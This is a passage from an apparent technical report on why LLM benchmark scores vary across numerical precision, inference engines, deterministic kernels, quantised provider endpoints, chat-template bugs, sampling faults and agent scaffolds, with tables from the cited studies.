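Computing with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of this variation. On AIME, each model got the same score on all 12 setups, and on the other tests the standard deviation was at most 0.8 points. With bfloat16, the DeepSeek model's text differed between setups on 99.6 per cent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 5.8 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. But full 32-bit inference doubles the memory and time required. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full 32-bit inference and is almost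 as stable.

For premise 4, it matters more whether any setup scores higher in general. Yuan and colleagues publish every score of the DeepSeek model on the six A100 setups, so readers can check this.

| Test | Questions | Range in bfloat16 | Average in bfloat16 | Average in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7–53.3% | 45.6% | 43.3% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 85.4–88.6% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
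| LiveCodeBench, easy | 182 | 69.8–74.2% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 206 | 27.2–32.0% | 28.9% | 30.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 123 | 5.7–7.3% | 6.2% | 5.3% |

More precise arithmetic gave a higher average score on three tests and a lower one on two. No setup did consistently well. For example, four GPUs with batches of 16 produced the best bfloat16 scores on AIME and MATH500 but the worst on the easy programming problems.

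Yuan and colleagues also ran the model at a temperature of 0.7. When they averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the six bfloat16 scores all fell between 54.2 and 55.2 per cent. The average was 54.9 per cent in bfloat16 and 54.4 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding made little difference. Temperature apparently made a much larger one, since the average at temperature 0 had been 45.6 per cent.

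### Six engines with the same weights

A different engine brings a whole set of different kernels. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion weights on four tests:

- GPQA-Diamond
- GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems
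- SimpleQA Verified, which asks short factual questions
- a newer version of LiveCodeBench

They kept the weights, GPU and 16-bit precision the same, set the temperature to 0, and ran one question at a time so that batching couldn't affect the results. They averaged 12 runs for each combination.

The largest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 78.5 per cent on GSM8K with transformers and 61.9 per cent with Ollama. Rounding explains little of this. Ollama was adding an extra marker to the start of the prompt, and its default settings penalised repetition. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker, tested separately, raised it by 7.4.

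Pape and colleagues then switched off individual features that affect rounding or the choice between tied tokens. One was prefix caching, which reuses earlier results when prompts begin with the same text. These changes moved GSM8K scores by at most 1.1 points. On GPQA-Diamond the largest shift was 3.5 points, or 7 of the 198 questions. Across the 21 GPQA-Diamond comparisons, the score rose in eight, fell in nine and stayed the same in four, and the average change was almost zero.

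The type of chip made little difference either. When Pape and colleagues moved two of the models from an H100 GPU to an L40, none of their GSM8K scores changed by more than a point.

The engines rarely changed the order of the models. Pape and colleagues compared each engine's ranking with the reference on each test, and 19 of the 20 rankings agreed. The exception was GPQA-Diamond with LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by 71 questions to 70. With transformers, Qwen3 4B won by 71 to 66.

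No engine was best for every model, and four of the six programs had the best average rank for at least one.

Pape and colleagues also measured how fast the programs ran, and the choice of program affected speed far more than correctness scores. With Qwen3 30B, SGLang produced 137 tokens per second and transformers produced 12, so a speed benchmark would rate SGLang 11 times as high. Both programs scored 91.74 per cent on GSM8K, and SGLang scored 4 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. With a reasoning version of the same model, SGLang was 12 times as fast and scored 1 point higher on GPQA-Diamond.

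### Kernels that always add in the same order

Batch-invariant kernels prevent the batch from affecting an answer by adding the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from earlier tokens) and normalisation (which rescales the numbers between steps).

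For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size, even when another would be faster. Attention is harder because the list grows with the text, and a kernel has to divide a long list among several cores to use them all. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four groups of 250, then use a different number of groups when the batch changes. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size, so it always divides 1,000 entries into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

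The batch-invariant kernels were also slower. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, vLLM took 26 seconds with its usual kernels and 55 with the batch-invariant ones. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62 per cent longer than with the usual kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent after the SGLang team built on these kernels.

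The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed a repeatable answer joined ten that didn't. All eleven then had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56 per cent. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM with larger models on four GPUs. Each token took between 1.6 and 10.3 times as long as normal, and some of the largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers.

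Newer methods have removed most of this slowdown. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that answers vary because the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their software fixes the choice of kernel in advance, and each token takes 4 to 17 per cent longer than normal. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, which adds 5 to 7 per cent overhead.

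Batch invariance makes a score repeatable, but there is no sign that it raises the score. Xin and colleagues ran GSM8K on SGLang at three levels of server load. With the normal kernels, the load changed the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's response on 790 of the 1,319 problems, but its final answer on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B's final answer changed on 16 problems, and its accuracy stayed between 94.6 and 94.9 per cent. In SGLang's repeatable mode, Qwen scored 93.6 per cent and Llama scored 94.7 per cent at all three loads.

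The answers are repeatable only if the chips, the engine and the choice of kernels stay the same. Someone who runs the test on another type of GPU may get a different score, but will get that same score each time they repeat the test there.

### Noise and bias

Software can bias a score by shifting its average, or add noise by scattering results around the same average. Goto's library shifted the average, since it would have made the Buffalo cluster faster on every run. A kernel that differs only in how it rounds seems to add noise. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026), which presents a faster way to answer several questions about one text, reports that rounding differences sometimes changed a token and then the rest of the answer, but did not systematically change the quality of the answers.

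These experiments measured accuracy only on models with between 4 and 70 billion weights, and mostly on short questions. An agent that works for hours produces far more text, so its runs probably diverge more often. There is no obvious reason why the diverging runs should succeed more often than the others, but none of these experiments tested whether they do. Much coarser arithmetic, as in quantisation, and faults in the serving software can shift the average score itself.

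Noise can still raise a published score if a developer runs a test several times and reports only the best result. On AIME, the DeepSeek model averaged 45.6 per cent across the six A100 setups and scored 53.3 per cent on the best one. A developer who tried all six and published the highest score would report almost 8 points more than the average without improving the model or the software.

The expected gain from picking the best run depends on the number of runs and how much their scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 6 is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 12 is 1.63. For the DeepSeek model on MATH500, with a standard deviation of 1.04 points, picking the best of 12 setups would add about 1.7 points. Averaging many attempts at each problem removes most of this gain. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each AIME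 problem, the best of the six bfloat16 setups was only 0.3 points above the mean.

Raising a score this way has little in common with tuning gemm. It requires no skill with kernels, since a developer could do the same by rerunning the test at a temperature above 0. The gain also disappears on new questions, whereas the users of the Buffalo cluster kept their gain.

Readers often can't tell which engine produced a score. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that linked to no code, only 36 per cent named the engine. The survey gives no evidence that researchers choose engines to inflate their results. Pape and colleagues recommend that testers commit to an engine before they see any scores, which would prevent such a choice.

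### Comparison with sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have asked, and another equally good set would give a somewhat different score. The standard error of a score p on N questions is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a score of 50 per cent on 30 questions, this is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. The largest spread that Yuan and colleagues found, 9.15 points on the 30 questions of AIME, is therefore about the same size as this standard error.

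The next table compares the two for the DeepSeek model on the six A100 setups in bfloat16.

| Test | Standard deviation across setups | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.4 points | 9.1 points |
| MATH500 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |

Sampling error is larger than the effect of rounding on all five tests, and it already includes that effect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains that sampling error has two parts. A different set of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently. Rounding is one reason why answers vary, so it contributes to the second part. The formula for sampling error covers both parts when the model answers each question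 once.

This also suggests that 9.15 points is an overestimate. Varying answers alone could cause an error that large only if all AIME problems were equally hard, and they clearly aren't. The figure comes from only 12 runs and differs a lot between the two types of GPU, with 5.4 points on the A100s and 11.8 on the L40S.

Rounding matters more when two models take the same test. If the questions happen to be easy, both models benefit, so part of the error from sampling questions cancels out, but the noise in each model's answers does not. In Wang's example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a gap between two overall scores has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to about 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang finds that varying answers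 usually add more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions does. Averaging is therefore especially useful, and it also reduces the noise from rounding.

The one change of rank that Pape and colleagues found is well within this noise. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the gap between two models on the same questions is about the same as that of a single score, which here is 3.4 points. Qwen3 4B led by 2.5 points with transformers and trailed by 0.5 with LMDeploy, so neither result is good evidence that one model was better than the other.

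## Compressed models and faulty serving

Rounding differences mostly scatter a model's scores around the same average, but other parts of the serving setup can lower the average by ten points or more. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that other companies can host them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked 29 providers in late 2025 and found that 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The providers' list prices differed less than their speed, length limits and error handling. The study didn't compare answer quality, but other testers have, and some of the gaps they found are large.

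### gpt-oss-120b at 11 providers

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 through 11 providers, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces the first results and those obtained after some providers had repaired their services. Each score is the median of 32 runs.

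| Provider | First results | By 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |

Six providers matched the 93.3 per cent (28 problems) that the model reached on the vLLM engine. Azure solved four fewer because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. The gap disappeared when Microsoft updated the engine. Microsoft hadn't chosen medium effort to save time, though it probably did give faster answers.

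CompactifAI scored low for a different reason. It sells compressed versions of open models, which it advertises as 4 to 12 times as fast with the original accuracy. Its version of gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of 30 problems. The compression was deliberate tuning for speed, but it also changed the model, so the score is weak evidence of how well the weights OpenAI released perform.

Amazon also fell short outside mathematics. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites Artificial Analysis results that put Amazon 6.3 points behind the leading provider on GPQA-Diamond.

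### Quantisation

The processor reads the model's weights from memory for every token it produces, so storing them in fewer bits allows faster output. It also lets the model fit on fewer chips.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. The usual format, FP4, represents 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Each small group of weights shares a scale that multiplies these values. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.07, −0.22, 0.31 and 0.60 are rounded to 0.05, −0.20, 0.30 and 0.60.

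The damage depends partly on when this rounding happens. Some developers include it in training, so the weights adapt to it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights already in 4 bits, so quantisation probably explains little of the table above, apart from CompactifAI's result. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format, FP8, and some providers then compressed it to FP4.

*Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a post on the blog collectgarbage, compared two of these FP4 services with Z.ai's own. Each service attempted 30 hard mathematics problems three times. Z.ai's service succeeded in 88 of its 90 attempts, and the FP4 services succeeded in 82 and 85. Gaps this small could be due to chance. The comparison also favoured Z.ai, because it used only problems that Z.ai's service had already solved once.

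The difference in answer length was clearer. Answers from DeepInfra's FP4 service were typically about 6 per cent longer than Z.ai's. Five answers from the two FP4 services reached the limit of 65,536 tokens without giving a result, while none of Z.ai's did so in the main test. Customers pay for all those tokens, and although DeepInfra's list price for output was 32 per cent lower than Z.ai's, each solved problem cost 11 per cent more on DeepInfra.

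Longer answers can also cancel the gain in speed. The blog cites a test of a small Qwen model in which 4-bit kernels ran 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. The compressed model still took 292 seconds to finish the benchmark, compared with 285 for the 16-bit model, because it wrote more.

For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek trained for 4-bit weights, the audit found no clear increase in the length of typical answers.

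Compressing a model after training need not reduce its accuracy much. According to the blog, when NVIDIA tested its own FP4 version of GLM-5.2 on five benchmarks, three scores rose and the largest fall was 0.81 points. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max)*, a comparison from autumn 2026, Nebius's FP4 service matched the accuracy of the uncompressed model and was the second fastest of 17. DeepInfra's FP4 service reached only 73 per cent of that accuracy and was the slowest. The two companies may quantise differently, or DeepInfra's service may have had some other problem.

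A provider's output can differ from that of the original weights without its answers being worse. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a statistical test to compare text from 31 commercial services with the output of Meta's released weights, and found that 11 services differed. But in *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how far providers' output departed from a reference and found little detectable link between the size of the departure and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. A provider can therefore fail a test of faithfulness to the weights and still get a normal benchmark score.

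### Chat templates and tool calls

A language model takes one continuous text as input, so the engine has to convert a conversation into that form. It uses a chat template, a short program supplied with the model that adds markers to show who is speaking. A mistake in the template gives the model input in a format it wasn't trained on.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how much this can matter. An engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a test with 4,000 requests, many of which call for the use of a tool. Moonshot's own API (the interface through which customers' programs send requests) produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM produced 218.

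The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security, it passed the template only those options that the template explicitly declared, and this one was undeclared. Without the marker, the model often continued with plain text instead of calling a tool.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM turned it into a list. The template expected text, so it copied the list's programming code into the prompt.
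- Kimi's tool calls carry labels such as "functions.search:2". If the model wrote just "search:2", vLLM's parser (the code that extracts tool calls from the output) crashed and discarded the whole call.

All three are plain errors, and none of them made the service usefully faster. After Moonshot corrected the template, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that doesn't fit an available tool.

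The Enforcer resembles Goto's library in that it raises a score without changing the model's weights. But a valid call can still be the wrong one, so a higher share of valid calls doesn't mean the model completes correspondingly more tasks.

Moonshot built the test to check other companies' services. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from November 2025 for 12 outside providers of the September version of Kimi K2. Six produced valid calls at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Four others did so 72 to 73 per cent of the time, close to the 73 and 76 per cent that Moonshot measured on SGLang and vLLM. Those four were probably running open-source engines without anything like the Enforcer.

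The verifier also checks whether a provider's service calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's API does. A model's output varies, so even Moonshot's API agreed with itself only 84 per cent of the time on average. Groq's service scored 70 per cent, although all its calls were valid. Nebius's scored 51 per cent and made about half as many calls as Moonshot's.

Moonshot competes with these providers, and the measure scores them on how closely they match Moonshot's own product rather than on whether their answers are correct. Artificial Analysis (2026), which has no service of its own to promote, also found large gaps in tool calling. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent on a test of tool use, compared with 37 per cent when Artificial Analysis ran the model itself.

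### Limits on length

Reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. The engine keeps intermediate results in memory for every token, so a provider can serve more users on the same chips by limiting output length. But if a model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, it never gives an answer.

Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond. Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras had lower token limits, so Epoch AI left them out of its comparison of providers. Including them would probably have made the published differences larger.

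Artificial Analysis let each service use its own maximum answer length. The GLM-5.2 providers with the shortest limits scored half the reference score or less on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A buyer can allow for a published limit, but it is an error for a service to accept a request for a longer answer and then cut the answer short, as some did in Epoch AI's tests.

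### Sampling faults at Anthropic

Even a developer that runs its own model can serve it badly. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The most widespread fault was a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load then increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.

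The other two faults affected sampling, the step in which the engine picks the next token. A misconfiguration on TPU servers sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The last fault was in the step before the engine picks a token, when it finds the most likely candidates and discards the rest. On TPUs, Anthropic used an approximate search for these candidates because it was faster. The search was supposed to err only on the least likely tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most likely one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic switched to an exact search, which was slightly less efficient.

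Both sampling faults arose in code meant to make the model run faster. Anthropic chose those optimisations without intending the damage, so tuning can't always be clearly separated from error.

The faults caused a decline that users noticed but Anthropic's benchmarks didn't detect, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Customers can also cause sampling problems. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores in user reports to wrong settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode.

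### Direction of the differences

Artificial Analysis now regularly measures providers' accuracy. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, it first gets reference scores by running the published weights on its own servers, with the developer's recommended settings and the highest recommended precision. It then gives every provider the same tests of tool use, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. A provider's index is the average of its three scores, each as a percentage of the reference score. If a provider got half the reference score on reasoning and matched it on the other two tests, its index would be (50 + 100 + 100)/3, or about 83 per cent.

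The table summarises the GLM-5.2 results alongside those from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and *Kimi K3 (Max)*, all from autumn 2026.

| Model | Services with a score | Range | Median | Below 100% | At 100% | Above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 78–104% | 98% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 73–100% | 98% | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 95–101% | 99% | 6 | 3 | 2 |

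Many of the small differences are probably noise, but the large ones are all below the reference. Eight of the 37 results are at least 7 per cent below it, and none is more than 4 per cent above. The highest result, 104 per cent of the reference, is from Amazon's gpt-oss-120b service, which had been among the worst a year earlier.

This pattern makes sense because the reference already follows the developer's instructions, so a provider that departs from them is more likely to lose accuracy than to gain it.

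Fast services aren't always less accurate. Cerebras ran gpt-oss-120b fastest, at 0.9 minutes per task, and reached 92 per cent of the reference. Together took 16.6 minutes and reached only 81 per cent. Slow services can have faulty templates too, and a provider can get much of its speed from better chips or kernels without compressing the model.

When tuning for speed changes a correctness score, it usually lowers it. LINPACK measures speed, so a faster library raised the score at Buffalo, and the 64-bit requirement prevented anyone from gaining speed by computing less precisely. A provider that compresses a model or shortens its answers gains speed or saves money, but usually gets the same correctness score or a lower one. A developer who wants a high score therefore has good reason to leave these optimisations out, unless the test has a tight time limit.

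### Published scores and purchased services

A developer may publish scores from a better setup than its customers receive. The published score could then be right for the weights but too high for the product. This clearly happens when customers buy from a poor third-party provider. Someone who chose gpt-oss-120b because it scored 37 per cent on tool use might get a service that scores 22 per cent.

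Scores can also differ when developers serve their own models through their own APIs. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own interface and the ChatCompletions format that many programs use. A customer who connects through ChatCompletions may get much worse performance than the higher score suggests.

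Default settings can widen the gap too. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding product from high to medium in March 2026 to reduce long waits. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, but users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. That month it also told Claude to keep its messages short, then removed the instruction after one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. Neither change affected direct API customers, so a score measured through the API would not have reflected either change.

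There is less evidence that developers routinely publish scores their models can't reproduce elsewhere. OpenAI reported 80.1 per cent for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that developers' scores on this test generally match independent ones. Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek's own service for DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the reference.

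Buyers of open-weight models can avoid much of the gap by changing provider. Chaudhary, a blogger, describes "exacto", an option on the marketplace OpenRouter that sends requests only to providers that score well on tool calling. Closed models are harder to check because outsiders can't run the weights. If a purchased service scores below the published figure, they can't tell whether the developer compressed the model, changed a setting or made a mistake.

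## Scaffolds around the model

Faster kernels rarely change a model's correctness score, and compressing the model usually lowers that score. A better scaffold can raise it by ten points or more without changing the weights, so premise 4 is strongest when "tuning" means work on the scaffold.

### What a scaffold does during one repair

On SWE-bench Verified, the model starts with a bug report and a copy of the project, which may contain hundreds of files. Everything else it reads comes through the scaffold. It never sees the tests that grade its fix, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains.

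The scaffold first has to get the right code in front of the model. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes SWE-agent, a scaffold with a search tool and a file viewer that shows only 100 lines at a time. A model may easily repair a faulty function when shown it but miss the fault among thousands of unrelated lines. If the scaffold cuts an error message when it shortens the record of earlier steps, the model can't use that message later.

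The model then uses tools to change the code. SWE-agent's editing tool includes a linter, a program that spots mistakes such as a missing bracket, so the model can correct them immediately. But tools can lower the score. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which made the whole attempt fail. Zhang and colleagues list a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

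Before the model submits, the scaffold can make it run the project's existing tests or write new ones. If a test fails, the scaffold can return the error to the model for another try, or start again from a clean copy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that checked their work were 13 to 87 per cent more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to check may also be easier to solve.

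Finally, a scaffold needs a rule for ending the attempt. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple scaffold that shows the model after each turn how many tokens it has left. Once the model exceeds the limit, it must submit its work as it stands. A limit that is too low cuts off good repairs, but without a limit a stuck model could repeat the same command indefinitely.

Small improvements at each step compound over a long task. Suppose a repair takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. It gets all ten right in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of attempts. If the scaffold catches half the mistakes and the model corrects them, the figure rises to 0.975¹⁰, or about 78 per cent.

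Zhang and colleagues tested several of these functions together on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each combination twice. Their minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved scaffold kept the context short and relevant, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

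| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |

Kimi gained mostly from the first set of changes and GLM from the second. With only 100 tasks, some of the smaller gains could be noise, but every model improved with each set of changes.

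### The same model in different scaffolds

On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points (55 of the 500 repairs) and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 (75 repairs). Brand and Denain give a larger gap for an older model, DeepSeek R1-0528. It scored 33 per cent with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6 per cent with Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through a fixed series of steps. Different organisations ran the two tests, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

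The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* covers a harder benchmark with 731 tasks in several programming languages. The paper compares Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, with OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

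The largest model leads the smallest by 13.1 points with Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 with Codex. Someone choosing between the two models could reach opposite conclusions about whether the larger one is worth its price, depending on the scaffold.

Claude Opus 4.6 needed no special scaffold on this benchmark. CAIS measured 56.7 per cent with Terminus-2, a standardised scaffold, above the 53.4 per cent that Anthropic had reported. For the earlier Opus 4.5, Zhang and colleagues cite 45.9 per cent in SEAL, another standardised scaffold, and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial product. CAIS got 51.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 with Terminus-2, so more than half of the 9.5-point gap between SEAL and Claude Code also appears between the two standardised scaffolds, although different teams ran them.

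The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. They compared benchmark-specific scaffolds with one general scaffold. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues, who also cite later HAL results, report that the general scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 to 34 per cent, GPT-5's from 46 to 12 per cent, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points.

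Those figures probably exaggerate the usual effect of a scaffold. In HAL's table, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, o3 repairs 23 of 50 faults (46 per cent) in one scaffold and none in another. An incompatibility, such as a tool format the model can't use, probably caused the zero. Most of the scores also come from a single run.

HAL's other large gap is harder to dismiss. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from the code. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists scores of 33.3 per cent with the general scaffold and 42.2 per cent with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. The page for *Claude Code* lists 77.8 per cent for the same model. Correcting some grading errors widened that lead, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that the benchmark was no longer a challenge.

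Opus 4.1, an older model, scored 42.2 per cent with Claude Code. A reader comparing that score with Opus 4.5's result in CORE-Agent would have thought the two models were equal, but when both used Claude Code, Opus 4.5 led by 35.6 points.

### Comparisons that found little difference

In other experiments, the scaffold hardly changed the pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model's pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. But one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

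With both models, failures in Goose mostly came from faulty reasoning, while OpenCode often did nothing until time ran out. Scaffold choice affected cost and waiting time much more than correctness, though fifty tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points in correctness.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two products, which people might expect to be the best scaffolds, with the two scaffolds METR normally uses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and has the model rate them.

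METR estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, essentially a tie. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5 per cent of them, so Codex may have been worse. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

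METR notes that these products usually work with a person who checks in on them. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user. The result weakens the idea that more engineering necessarily brings a higher score, but it doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant, since METR compared the products with scaffolds that already worked well.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found both large and small scaffold effects in one experiment. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace announced the hypotheses before running five models in three scaffolds. One scaffold was ReAct, another wrote a plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

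On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent in its worst scaffold and 84 in its best. GPT-5.5's scores differed across scaffolds by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace concludes that a score from one scaffold is a "scaffold-conditional" estimate rather than a property of the model.

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service. Counting those as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. Excluding them could favour the planning scaffolds if the fault mostly affected difficult web searches. ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, so the gap isn't due to the loop alone. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and their estimated benefits for Opus were nearly equal.

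Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a cleaner comparison because it had no such failures. On the harder questions, it scored 86.0 per cent when it planned first and 75.2 per cent with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of almost 11 points between scaffolds with the same tools.

Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, and the CAIS results fit that prediction. But on GAIA's harder questions, the gap between scaffolds was largest for Opus, the most capable Claude model in the study. The same planning step can also help one model and hurt another. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Opus, scored 22.6 per cent on the easier questions when it planned first, 23 points below its best scaffold.

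### A scaffold rewritten by an AI agent

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known gain on Terminal-Bench 2, from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. Lin and colleagues began with a scaffold that gave GPT-5.4 only a command line. After the model had attempted all 89 tasks at least twice, a second agent summarised why attempts had succeeded or failed. A third edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks the edits would fix. Both of these agents also ran on GPT-5.4. The system undid edits that didn't work, and Lin and colleagues kept the best scaffold from ten rounds.

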